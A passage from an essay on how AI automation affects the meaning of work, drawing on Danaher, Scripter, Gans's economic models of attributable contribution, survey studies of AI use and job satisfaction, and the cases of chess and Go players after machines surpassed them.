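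Danaher also argues that paid work is a bad place to look for them. He thinks the system around jobs gives employers arbitrary power, makes employment insecure, rewards people unequally and takes over their free time, though he doesn't claim that happy workers are deluded. It makes sense for each person to take a job, but when everyone does, the system keeps going. He adds that commercial pressure spoils craft, drawing on the sociologist Richard Sennett's argument that the profit motive often makes craftspeople sacrifice skill to mass production. With no client waiting, the illustrator could spend 60 hours on a fox instead of 25. Hauskeller (2017), discussing Danaher's earlier paper, quotes his term for what people would regain, "authorial control" over their lives.

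Danaher admits that machines may also take over unpaid pursuits such as scientific discovery, which would weaken his case. His examples are also weaker than he needs, because they show that people can find unpaid activities rewarding, but most people who play sports after work have an income from something else. Danaher's own example is his unpaid blog, but he is a professional academic and says the blog is indirectly connected to his job. He is fairly confident that blogging develops his skills, but less sure that it contributes to society or brings him status, which makes sense because those two goods depend on other people and are harder to secure alone.

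Commercial pressure can also improve a person's skill. An illustrator who has avoided drawing horses for years might have to learn when a publisher pays her to illustrate a book about a stable. Whether clients improve or weaken her skill probably depends on what they ask for and how much time they give her.

*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* argues that a life without wage work would lose specific sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough, for example through various kinds of social work. This position falls between Danaher's and the view that losing paid work would be a disaster.

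### Can people swap one source of meaning for another?

Scripter accepts that people could in principle live meaningful lives without jobs. He objects that arguments like Danaher's identify sources of meaning but don't show whether a particular person can use them. A 52-year-old art director may know that choirs, gardens and local politics make other people's lives meaningful and still find no meaning in them herself.

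Scripter argues that people build up meaning over a lifetime. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so central to someone's life that it gives them a reason to go on living. He also draws on the concept of a practical identity, which is what a person values herself as, such as an illustrator. Nobody can adopt a new identity just by deciding to. Years spent becoming a good designer may even make other pursuits harder to take up, because the designer lacks the training for them and doesn't see herself as the kind of person who does them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

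Automation could make the loss of meaning worse by taking away a source of meaning suddenly (a "meaning whack") or by eliminating a whole kind of source, such as a role or skill (a "meaning wipe"). A long-haul trucker whose company closes can look for another trucking job. If self-driving trucks replace the occupation within a few years, the trucker loses that option and has little time to build a new identity.

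Scripter's argument applies more strongly to some professions than to others. A trucker can't drive an 18-wheeler around in the evenings for pleasure. An illustrator who keeps drawing after work doesn't have to replace drawing with something else, so she can hold on to more of her project than a trucker can. But she may lose her identity as a professional, since a professional is by definition someone who earns a living from the skill. If the publisher sent her $20,000 a year to do nothing, she would have the money but not that identity, which depends on people paying her to draw.

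Scripter limits his claim to people who have already built their lives around work, and he allows that some of them will adapt easily. Susskind, whom he discusses at length, expects that people who grew up in a society without jobs would find meaning in whatever they spent their time on. Scripter can agree, because those people would have no lost career to grieve for. His philosophical arguments and reported cases give good reasons to expect that some displaced people will struggle, but they don't provide an estimate of how many.

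### Is payment a form of recognition?

Scripter connects meaning to having a particular job. Recognition theories can connect it to pay itself, and they are the best argument against treating lost income and lost meaning as separate. The philosopher Axel Honneth, as Gheaus and Herzog summarize him, argues that work is a necessary setting for one form of recognition, esteem for people's achievements. In a society where most people contribute through paid jobs, payment is one way others acknowledge that a contribution matters. If recognition is part of what makes work meaningful, and payment is part of recognition, then cutting the illustrator's fee from $500 to $25 in itself makes her work less meaningful.

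This would explain why a wealthy novelist might be hurt by a small advance, even though the money makes no difference to how she lives. It also fits complaints about unequal pay. A translator who earns less than a colleague for the same work has a grievance beyond the missing money, because the lower rate implies that her work is worth less. Gheaus and Herzog mention cultural prejudice as one cause of low pay in jobs that women have traditionally done.

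Many writers closely connect pay with social standing. Scripter quotes the technologist Kai-Fu Lee, who writes that a regular paycheck has become a way of "signaling to people that one is a valued member of society". He also quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks people who lose their jobs come to see themselves as "freeloaders". An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2018) describes the American belief that having a job is the only path to dignity. In Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel traces much populist anger to a sense that money and prestige go to people who manage money instead of people who produce valuable goods.

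One reply is that people often honor work without paying for it. Volunteer firefighters and lifeboat crews are respected in their towns more than most well-paid consultants are. Recognition theorists can answer that much unpaid work, especially care in the home, gets little respect, partly because it is unpaid. They might add that people admire volunteers partly for giving up time they could have been paid for. An illustrator who gives a hospital a drawing worth $500 makes a more visible sacrifice than one whose drawings would sell for $5.

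High pay doesn't guarantee esteem. Gheaus and Herzog imagine a team of insurance brokers who develop a policy that helps their customers. The brokers are skilled and fond of one another, but the public thinks badly of insurers and doesn't understand the new product, so the brokers get no recognition for it.

Ariely and colleagues also found that even slight acknowledgement from a stranger can lead people to do more work on the same pay scale. They asked 104 students at MIT to find pairs of letters on sheets of paper, for 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after it. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed 9.0 sheets on average, and nearly half carried on until the pay had fallen to zero. When the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, students completed 6.8, only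 slightly more than the 6.3 completed by students whose sheets were shredded immediately.

A price also doesn't reliably show what a buyer thinks of someone's work. The publisher in the earlier example valued the illustrator's fox at $800 both before and after the image generator arrived. Her fee fell because there was now a cheap substitute, though nobody thought less of her drawing. If she feels that the publisher now respects her less, she may be mistaken.

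A recognition theorist could accept this and still say the loss is real. Shaking hands is only a convention, but refusing someone's hand is an insult wherever the convention holds. Similarly, people may treat a professional fee as a mark of respect even though scarcity sets its size. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Althorpe and Finneron-Burns quote, calls the link between work and esteem a cultural belief that could change. That is a good reason to think people could one day separate recognition from pay, but it is less comforting to an illustrator who loses paid work while her neighbors still tie esteem to work.

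Payment is therefore best seen as one of several forms of recognition, and it matters more to some people than to others. An illustrator who cared mainly about the respect of other illustrators can keep most of her recognition, while one who measured her success by her fees will lose much of it. The table divides excellence and recognition into parts because pay affects those parts differently.

| Good | Relation to pay | If the illustrator draws without pay |
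|---|---|---|
| Internal goods, such as seeing how to compose a picture | Independent of pay | She still has them whenever she draws |
| Excellence that takes years to develop | Helped by pay | She has fewer hours to practice and no editor to correct her |
| Contribution to others | Helped by pay | Children can enjoy her pictures, but she finds it harder to reach them |
| Community | Helped by pay | She can join a drawing group, but sees less of people in publishing |
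| Recognition from people who know the craft | Independent of pay | Other illustrators can admire her work as before |
| Recognition from the wider public | Partly made of pay | She loses the fee as a sign that her work counts |
| Identity as a professional | Partly made of pay | She is now a librarian who draws |

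## Can work lose its meaning while the pay continues?

An illustrator who keeps her full salary can still end up with less reason to care about her work. Economists can put a rough price on that loss, because people accept lower pay for work they find worthwhile.

### What scientists give up to do research

Suppose a biologist has two job offers. One company pays $120,000 a year and tells her what to work on. The other pays $100,000 and lets her choose some of her projects and publish the results. If she takes the second job, the freedom must be worth at least $20,000 a year to her. That $20,000 is a compensating wage difference, in this case lower pay accepted for attractive work.

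Ordinary pay data tend to hide these differences, because the ablest scientists often get both more money and more freedom. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern got around this by comparing the different job offers each biologist in a group had received, which held ability constant. The offers that gave a biologist more freedom to do and publish research paid less.

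Experiments with simpler tasks have mostly had similar results. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reviews studies in which people worked harder, and in some cases accepted lower pay, when they thought a task mattered. Dur and van Lent found little sign of such a difference for useless jobs. This may be because people often discover that a job is pointless only after starting it, whereas a biologist can see in advance which company will let her publish.

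Suppose the second company stops letting the biologist choose her projects but still pays her $100,000. She has lost something worth at least $20,000 a year to her, but the payroll records show no change. If the company raises her salary to $120,000 to keep her, the records show a raise. Pay can therefore stay the same or rise while the work gets worse.

### A machine that nobody uses

In *Replaceable but Employed*, Joshua Gans (2026) argues that a machine can take away part of a job's meaning without doing any of the work. In his economic model, workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. That difference, called a worker's attributable contribution, is the value of what the worker produces minus the fallback, which is the value that would exist if that worker did not do the task.

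Suppose a translator puts a hospital's discharge instructions into Vietnamese, and an hour of his work is worth $100 to the hospital. If he stayed at home, a bilingual nurse would do a hurried version worth $20, so he contributes $80. Then a company invents software that could do a version worth $90. The hospital doesn't buy it, and patients still get his translations. But if he stayed at home now, the hospital could use the software instead, so his contribution has fallen to $10.

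Suppose he would give up 4 cents in pay for every dollar of useful output he produces, and another 20 cents for every dollar of it that depends on him. His next best job, writing product descriptions, pays $50 an hour and means nothing to him.

| For each hour of translation | Before the invention | After the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Value of his output | $100 | $100 |
| Fallback | $20 | $90 |
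| Attributable contribution | $80 | $10 |
| What producing something useful is worth to him | $4 | $4 |
| What his own contribution is worth to him | $16 | $2 |
| Lowest wage he would accept | $30 | $44 |
| Hospital's gain if it pays him that wage | $70 | $56 |

Before the invention, he valued the meaning of his hospital work at $20, so $30 from the hospital was as good to him as $50 for writing product descriptions. Afterward, his output, hours and colleagues are the same, but he values the meaning at $6, so the hospital would have to pay him $44 to match the $50.

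### Who bears the cost?

The answer depends on whether his wage can change. Suppose first that the software costs too much for any hospital to run. If wages adjust freely, the hospital has to raise his pay from $30 to $44 an hour or lose him. He ends up as well off as before, and the hospital pays $14 an hour more for the same work.

If an old contract already pays him $50 an hour, he has $20 more than he needs to stay. That $20 is his rent, counting meaning as well as money. After the invention he would still rather stay than leave, so the hospital has no reason to pay him more, and he bears the whole $14 loss. If the contract pays $38, his rent is only $8. He absorbs the first $8 of the loss, and the hospital has to pay the other $6 or look for a new translator. Gans finds that inherited contracts shift the loss onto workers up to the size of their rent. Well-protected employees are therefore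 the most likely to lose meaning while their pay stays the same.

Next, suppose the cost of running the software falls to $25 an hour and wages adjust freely. The software would give the hospital a gain of $65 ($90 minus $25). That is less than the $70 the hospital gained from the translator in his original job. But he now costs more, and the gain from employing him is only $56, so the hospital replaces him with the software.

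A developer who sells access to the software can charge the hospital up to $9 an hour, the difference between $65 and $56. The developer can charge this fee only because the invention removed meaning from the translator's work. If the translator's sense of contribution had been unaffected, the hospital would have refused the software even for free. At that price, the hospital is $14 an hour worse off than before the invention, the developer is $9 better off, and the translator is no better or worse off in his new job. Together they lose $5 an hour, even though the invention is profitable for the developer.

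The same logic affects which tasks a developer chooses. Suppose another translator handles insurance contracts, finds no meaning in them and earns $40 an hour, the same as her next best job would pay. If the software is equally good at her work and costs the same to run, the developer could charge her employer only $5. The $30 job is the better target because its wage has to rise to $44 once the software exists, even though someone looking only at current wages would expect the developer to target the $40 job first.

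Gans adds that the developer can profit from lost meaning only where wages respond to it. If a contract leaves the translator to bear the loss, his employer has no new cost to avoid. A hospital that never adopts the software still ends up with a less satisfied translator or a larger wage bill, and nobody compensates it. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who took no part in the decision.

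The numbers all depend on how much people care about being needed, and there is some reason to doubt that they care so much. Most employees were replaceable long before AI. A school with 50 good applicants for a post could replace its teacher with someone nearly as capable, so her fallback might already be $95 out of $100. Yet *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) counts teaching among the occupations with high satisfaction and meaning. Perhaps teachers rarely think about the applicants who were turned away. Also, a replacement teacher leaves a gap wherever they would otherwise have worked, so the school system still has one teacher fewer. Software can fill the post without leaving a gap elsewhere, which makes the original teacher unnecessary in a way that a rival applicant does not.

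It is also debatable whether every such loss is a harm, since a worker may have wrongly believed that nobody else could do the job properly, and the software may only have corrected that belief. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the paper, Gans acknowledges that his measure of welfare includes meaning based on beliefs that a truthful demonstration might dispel. The translator in the example, however, was right that patients depended on him. Before the software existed, they depended on him for $80 of every $100, and now they don't, so in Wolf's terms he has lost a reason as well as a feeling.

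In a second model by the same economist, *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026), workers like some of their tasks enough to spend unpaid time on them. Suppose a programmer's contract pays her for at least 10 hours of design and 20 hours of testing a week, and she enjoys design enough to spend 15 hours on it. The extra hours don't save her employer money, because in the model the total wage bill for a given division of time is the same as under a contract that prices the whole job. But a contract that only sets minimums can't stop her from doing more design than her employer wants, while automating the design work can. This gives employers a reason to automate a task because workers like it, which Gans calls a containment motive for automation. A salary that covers the whole job and specifies how she divides her time would remove the problem. Payroll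 data would miss much of this too, since two jobs with the same paid hours can contain different amounts of work that people enjoy.

### When the machine does the crucial part

The hospital translator writes every sentence himself, but in many jobs the machine has already taken over the part that mattered most. John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm discuss this situation in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*. Like Tasioulas, they see achievement as a large part of what makes work meaningful. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the effort it took, how the person's own activity produced it, and whether the person acted voluntarily.

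A chemist might use software that proposes a molecule for a new drug, run the tests it specifies, and find that the drug works. She worked hard and willingly, and the drug is as valuable as if she had thought of the molecule herself, but it is less closely connected to her skill. Writers on AI ethics use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person deserves the blame. Danaher and Nyholm's "achievement gap" is the opposite case, a good result for which no person deserves much credit.

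Their account and Gans's can disagree about the same worker because being needed and achieving something are separate goods, and a machine can remove either one. The hospital translator has no achievement gap while he does all the translating, however good the unused software is. The chemist may have a large one, but if nobody else in the company could run the tests, the drug would not exist without her, and her attributable contribution would be high. Similarly, a night guard who holds the only key to a laboratory is indispensable to the work there but achieves none of it.

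Someone who finds meaning in practices, in MacIntyre's sense, can reply that achievement is the wrong thing to measure. Nurses care for patients who will die anyway, and researchers spend ten years on a problem that somebody else solves. Such work may be among the most meaningful there is even if it ends without an achievement to anyone's credit, because it consists of judging, responding and getting better at something that has no natural end. On this view, the chemist's work is still worthwhile if she decides what to test and learns from the results, whoever gets the credit for the molecule. A defender of achievement could say that the nurse achieves something too, such as a comfortable afternoon for the patient. That stretches the idea of achievement a long way, and it doesn't explain how the researcher's ten years could be meaningful.

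The little evidence available favors the reply. In an experiment by Zhang and Amos (2026) that Nikolova and colleagues review, people read descriptions of jobs and judged the work less meaningful when AI did the creative part, largely because they expected less autonomy and fewer chances to use their skills. In another experiment, people judged work more meaningful when it involved making decisions alongside an AI system than when it involved only monitoring the system. Participants in both studies were imagining the jobs, so their answers show what people expect to miss.

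IAI's *AI won’t steal your job, just make it meaningless* predicts that most people will stay employed, but in jobs that new technology has made worse. An executive in The Straits Times' *Why AI’s gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026) may be one of them. He told a class, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." Machines were taking over more of the tasks that had once defined his job, and he could no longer tell where he fitted in.

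### Does AI reach the enjoyable tasks or the dull ones?

An illustrator's 40-hour week might include 25 hours of drawing and 15 hours of invoices, emails and file conversions. If AI takes over the paperwork and she spends those hours drawing, her job gets better. If it takes over the drawing, she is left with the paperwork. So whether AI makes jobs more or less meaningful depends heavily on which tasks it is good at.

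In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. They answered 33 questions about how each task felt, including whether it gave them freedom, made them happy or seemed pointless. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They compared 3,179 of these tasks that were likely to be exposed to AI, meaning those in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents, with 2,349 that were not. Exposed tasks scored higher on happiness, freedom and creativity. Less exposed tasks depended more on meeting people in person, noticing their emotions and building relationships.

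A language model asked to play a worker may repeat the common belief that creative tasks are fun. Ranjit and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the human ratings. Six of the seven features that had distinguished exposed tasks from the rest still did, all except whether a task requires new ideas. The finding about freedom and happiness is therefore better supported than the one about creativity. Also, "exposed" means only that AI could do the task or greatly speed it up, and a worker may enjoy drawing just as much when it goes faster.

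Older studies reported that the jobs easiest to automate tended to be unsatisfying, partly because they were repetitive. O'Neill and colleagues tested this relationship in 417 occupations, using estimates of automation risk from 2013 and estimates of exposure to language models from 2023. They took scores for job satisfaction and meaning from surveys by Payscale, a company that collects pay data. The most automatable jobs scored lower when they used the 2013 estimates, but the relationship weakened or even reversed with the 2023 estimates, which placed occupations such as therapists and senior executives among those under threat.

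Part of this reversal may come from the measures. The 2013 figures estimate how likely a computer is to take over an occupation, while the 2023 figures estimate how much of the work language models could speed up. A therapist who uses a language model to write her notes in half the time counts as exposed on the 2023 measure but at little risk of replacement on the 2013 one. O'Neill and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone's job had become less meaningful. They show that AI can now affect work that people care about, which is a necessary condition for the loss of meaning but does not show that the loss has occurred.

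Workers tend to want AI to take over the tasks they find meaningless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, with 620 ratings in all. The workers rated whether tasks felt pointless, unnecessary, embarrassing to explain, irrelevant to the organization's goals or done only for appearances. When a task scored one standard deviation higher on this measure, workers' desire for AI to do it entirely was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less meaningful.

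Software that recorded vital signs would clearly improve that nurse's job. Workers rated processing loan applications among the most pointless tasks, and few loan officers would miss it. So there is a good case that AI can make jobs better by removing drudgery, but it depends on what fills the time afterward. Most of the Danish chatbot users whom Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed spent the time they saved on other tasks, which for the nurse could mean more patients or more forms.

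### How have people at work reacted so far?

Nikolova and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on whether AI changes the meaning of a task. They registered their plan in advance and surveyed representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants read that many people drink too little water, then rated three slogans for a campaign to change that. Everyone rated the same slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI software had.

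Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, a summary by the researchers, reports that participants rated how meaningful the task was before and after seeing the slogans. The average initial rating was about 5 out of 7. The AI label lowered meaning by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with the human label. A random person who saw the AI label would report a worse change in meaning than a random person who saw the human label only about 52% of the time.

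The effect on effort was larger. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan, and 26% did. The AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 24%, and most of the effect came from the Dutch sample. Nikolova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an AI label instead made people work longer at a follow-up reading task, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

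The result doesn't clearly support Gans. A machine that writes slogans makes one more human slogan less necessary, but participants also rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive when they carried the AI label, which should have made their own seem more useful to the campaign. Perhaps they concluded that an organization that asks software for its slogans doesn't take the campaign seriously. The study shows that people respond to who made something even when the thing itself is the same. But participants spent only a few minutes on a task that none of them relied on for a living, so the experiment doesn't show how a copywriter would feel after a year of working alongside such software.

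Working with AI can also make people less interested in their next task. In online experiments that Suqing Wu and colleagues published in 2025, participants who completed one task with generative AI and then did a different one alone reported more boredom and less intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, a study of employees over time, found that people who used AI more at the first survey had lower intrinsic motivation at the second, after accounting for their initial motivation, and slightly more burnout. The study could not rule out that something else, such as a growing workload, had caused both.

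Other results are more positive or neutral. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that access to ChatGPT increased job satisfaction, but the increase had disappeared two weeks later. In Finland, people who used AI intensively were about as satisfied with their jobs as people who did not, and slightly more engaged. Giuntella and colleagues (2025) found that working in an occupation exposed to AI was generally unrelated to job or life satisfaction, though people who worked with AI directly reported slightly lower well-being.

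These small averages are less surprising given how little of the working day involves AI. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it for only 5.2% of all working hours. If every one of those hours had become half as meaningful, the average hour would have lost less than 3% of its meaning. The figures so far are consistent with Danaher and Nyholm's account, in which an achievement gap opens only where a machine does the work. They fit less well with Gans's account, in which a capable machine only has to exist. If the existence of such machines had made people feel dispensable on a large scale, workers in exposed occupations should already be less satisfied than others, whether or not they use AI. Satisfaction is a loose measure of meaning, and many workers may not yet know what current systems can do, so the evidence counts against a large effect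 so far but is little help in predicting a later one.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely cited 2024 paper, should not be used as evidence on this question. It reported that an AI tool made materials scientists far more productive and that most of them became less satisfied with their work, which seemed to show well-paid experts losing the creative part of their job. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Articles written before then, and some written since, cite the paper as evidence.

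*Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) offers more reliable evidence, from a survey of 403 professional writers. Those who treated AI as a collaborator tended to report higher productivity and satisfaction, along with habits that suggest their skills may decay. Those who treated it as a rival did more to maintain their skills but were less satisfied and under more strain. Writers who treated it as both kept up their skills and were productive, but were less satisfied than those who saw it only as a collaborator. Because the survey captured a single moment, it cannot show whether seeing AI as a rival makes writers less satisfied or whether dissatisfied writers are more likely to see it as a rival. But it does suggest a trade-off between enjoying the work now and staying good at it. If MacIntyre is right that the best rewards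 of a practice come only to people who do it well, the contented collaborators may be losing the skill they will need for those rewards later.

### Fear for the job and loss of its meaning

People who expect a machine to replace them may become discouraged well before it does, while they are still on full pay. But they may be troubled by the income they expect to lose rather than by a loss of meaning in their work.

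Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study in the journal *Frontiers in Public Health* that surveyed 337 Chinese employees in information and communication technology. The employees first reported how much they worried about new technology replacing staff, how meaningful they found their work and how much they tended to overwork. A month later they answered questions about burnout. Employees who worried more also tended to overwork more, and this link was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful. Those who overworked showed more signs of burnout in the second survey. The researchers call this behavior defensive workaholism, according to SmarterArticles.

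The researchers measured burnout only once, so they couldn't tell whether it rose during the month. They also didn't show that anyone's work had lost its meaning. The workers who cared most seem to have responded to the threat by holding on to their work more tightly, nearly the opposite of the executive who wondered why he bothered going in. The survey is stronger evidence that the prospect of displacement hurts more when people find their work meaningful than that it makes their work feel meaningless.

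Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* uses four waves of Gallup surveys conducted in the United States between 2023 and early 2026. Workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear that their job would disappear within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. More anxious workers also reported lower job satisfaction and engagement, more burnout and more interest in finding another job. In workplaces with well-structured management, AI use was not associated with higher anxiety. A company's own conduct may therefore determine much of how its staff experience AI.

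Yamada (2026) tried to establish cause and effect in Japan, and concluded that anxiety about AI erodes both engagement and the sense that work is meaningful. An anxious temperament could make people both worry about AI and think poorly of their jobs. To isolate the anxiety that comes from the technology, Yamada used measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI and automation, which don't depend on a worker's temperament. This method is valid only if anxiety is the sole way exposure affects meaning. If Gans is right, an exposed worker who feels perfectly secure could still find the job less meaningful because a machine could do it. Danaher and Nyholm's argument, if right, means the job could also lose meaning because a machine is already doing the best part. In both cases, Yamada's method would wrongly attribute the loss of meaning to anxiety.

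Accounts of programmers, engineers and scientists have the same difficulty. Hale (2026), in *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers*, reports that more of them have seen colleagues leave after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". Twenty people can see the same colleague resign, so the number who have seen someone leave may be much larger than the number who left. Horwath (2026), in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?*, describes a different source of gloom, a growing suspicion among people in technology that most knowledge work was always pointless. These workers doubt that their output was ever useful, and usefulness is the one part of meaning that Gans's machine does not affect.

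A better test would follow people whose income is safe. Tenured professors and many civil servants can be nearly certain of their salaries for decades, no matter what software can do. If their sense of purpose fell as AI got better at their work, fear of losing money would not explain it well.

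## Does an activity keep its meaning when a machine does it better and nobody pays?

An illustrator who works at a library and draws only for herself no longer earns money from drawing. If a better image generator makes her drawing feel pointless, the reason can't be money. Philosophers disagree about whether it should feel pointless. Machines have already overtaken chess players, Go players, hobby programmers and mathematicians, many of whom had little or no income at stake.

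### O'Brien's argument

In *All Play and No Work?*, the philosopher Gary O'Brien (2025) considers work that is valuable in itself and in which people find meaning, such as scientific and philosophical research and the creation of art. He argues that if AI systems could one day do this work more efficiently than people can, it might become pointless for people to do it.

O'Brien thinks AI could harm skilled work in two ways. It could reduce people's incentives to do the work, so that fewer people learn how and humanity loses many of its skills. Even if people carry on, the mere existence of the machines would undermine the meaning and value of what they do. Incentives include pay, so an art student who gives up because nobody will ever buy her pictures is partly responding to a lack of income, while one who gives up because an image generator draws better than she ever will is not responding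 to income at all.

He considers this harm distinct from that of automating merely useful work, and harder to solve. People dig ditches because they want ditches, so if a machine digs them, people still get what they wanted, and a digger with another source of income may be glad to stop. But if research is valuable partly as something people do, getting the results from a machine doesn't make up for no longer doing it.

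The argument seems to conflict with its own starting point. O'Brien is discussing activities that are valuable in themselves, but efficiency matters when an activity is a means to something else. People still go for strolls even though a taxi would cross town faster.

Some activities are worth doing for their own sake only until their goal is reached, and this offers one way to resolve the conflict. Suppose 30 volunteers spend a night searching a forest for a lost child. People would honor their effort even if it failed, so its worth doesn't lie only in the result. But if a drone finds the child at 2 a.m., anyone who knows this and keeps searching is wasting their time. Someone walking in the same forest for pleasure has no reason to stop, because the walk doesn't depend on finding the child.

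O'Brien's argument is strong for work that resembles the search but weak for work that resembles the walk. A chemist looking for a malaria drug is mostly doing the first kind. An illustrator trying to get a horse's hind legs right is mostly doing the second, because a machine's perfect horse doesn't teach her to draw one. Gans's fallback, what would exist without this worker, matters a great deal in work like the chemist's and hardly at all in work like the illustrator's.

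### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need, and argued that people there would spend their time playing games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but golfers accept a rule against this so that they can play golf. In a world without necessary obstacles, anything difficult that people still chose to do would be a game in this sense. One of Suits's characters keeps doing science even though computers already hold all the answers, much as people do crosswords without looking up the solutions.

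Danaher recommends withdrawing from work into a life of games. In an essay for IEET, he draws on Suits and on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argued that achieving something difficult can be valuable even when the goal is trivial. In golf, for example, it takes years to learn to put a ball in a hole in four strokes from 400 yards away, though it doesn't matter to anyone whether the ball is there. Danaher concludes that a life of games would allow people to flourish, though not in the way traditional accounts of the good life describe.

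O'Brien rejects this utopia. He thinks the threat to meaning is a reason to slow AI development, although other considerations could outweigh it. The disagreement depends on whether people lose something important when their goals become trivial. Tasioulas holds that an achievement is worth more when its goal is worthier, so a scientist who reworks a solved problem for the challenge achieves less than one who solves it when people need the answer. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, similarly connects the value of work to its role in sustaining the common good, a role few games have.

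Suits had doubts too. Near the end of his book, the people in his utopia decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

Defenders of games can reply that games also create needs. A goalkeeper who stays at home spoils the match for 21 other people. If nobody else will play in goal, they really do need her in particular, even though the aim of the game is arbitrary. A doctor is needed for something more important, but being needed in a game may be enough for many people who would never have cured a disease.

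### Lederman and the end of discovery

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers the hope scientists and philosophers have of being first to discover something. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had been there a month earlier. Lederman, who grew up admiring polar explorers, writes that discoveries are scarce in the same way, because "a territory, once seen, can't be seen first again." If machines make all the discoveries, people can no longer build their lives around making them.

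Lederman once thought this would be an irreparable loss, but now thinks that what matters about a discovery is its effects. Alexander Fleming saved a huge number of lives by discovering penicillin. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had been worse.

The example shows that being first adds little to a life like Fleming's, but it leaves open how much being needed adds. The alien never sent any penicillin to Earth, so Fleming's patients would still have died without him. An AI system that discovers a drug before a chemist does will usually make the chemist unnecessary as well.

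Lederman thinks serving other people's needs is clearly good in itself, so a world where machines met all those needs would lack something of value. But he also thinks most jobs are bad, and that it is narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. He expects love, friendship, art and Suits's games, which he prefers to call "artificial projects", to more than make up for the loss.

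Lederman still grieves. He compares his grief to that of older people in his wife's home valley in the Italian Alps, where the local dialects have several words for chestnuts prepared in different ways. The young no longer speak these dialects, and older people mourn the loss without wishing to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman was trained to produce knowledge rather than merely acquire it, and he doubts that he could adapt. This agrees with Scripter's view that people who have already built their lives around work will find it hardest to replace. It also means that a mathematician's distress is good evidence of a personal loss but weak evidence that the world has become worse overall.

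### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have had the longest time to get used to machines that play better than they do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. Lederman observes that chess has never been more popular. Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million registered members. Top players can still make a good living, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Many registered accounts are probably inactive, and only two people shared that prize fund, so neither figure is much help in estimating what an ordinary professional earns.

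Amateur chess players are the better test of this question because nobody pays them. A typical club player in 1996 already knew that thousands of people could beat her easily. Deep Blue was one more opponent who could, and she could still try to beat the person across the board. Tournament rules also exclude computers, so a computer can ruin a tournament only if somebody cheats.

The popularity of chess doesn't prove that nobody lost anything when computers became better at it, because most people who took it up in the last 20 years already knew that computers were better, and anyone who minded could choose another hobby. Jason Polak, replying to Lederman's essay, complained that computers had made the world championship less interesting by turning much of it into technical preparation. He thinks this is why some people now play Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions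 so that players can't memorize openings.

The best-known reaction in Go came from Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion who lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. Losing to AI, he said, "in a sense, meant my entire world was collapsing". He said that even if he became the best player, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". Tournaments for human players still paid prize money, so a professional of his standing could have kept earning a living, but the reasons he gave were about the game losing its meaning.

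Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and went on to win several more international titles. Other professionals kept playing too. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play rose after AlphaGo and that players more often tried moves nobody had made before in the same position. Players could therefore still get the internal goods of Go, which come from playing it well, though better play doesn't prove that they enjoyed the game more.

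Lee and Ke lost to the same program, so a player's aims seem to matter more than the strength of the machine. Lee had wanted to be the best at Go, and after 2016 he could only hope to be the best human. An amateur who had never hoped to be either did not suffer that loss. Age may matter too, since Lee was 33 when he lost and had already won most of the major titles, while Ke was 19.

### A hobby site that closed its index

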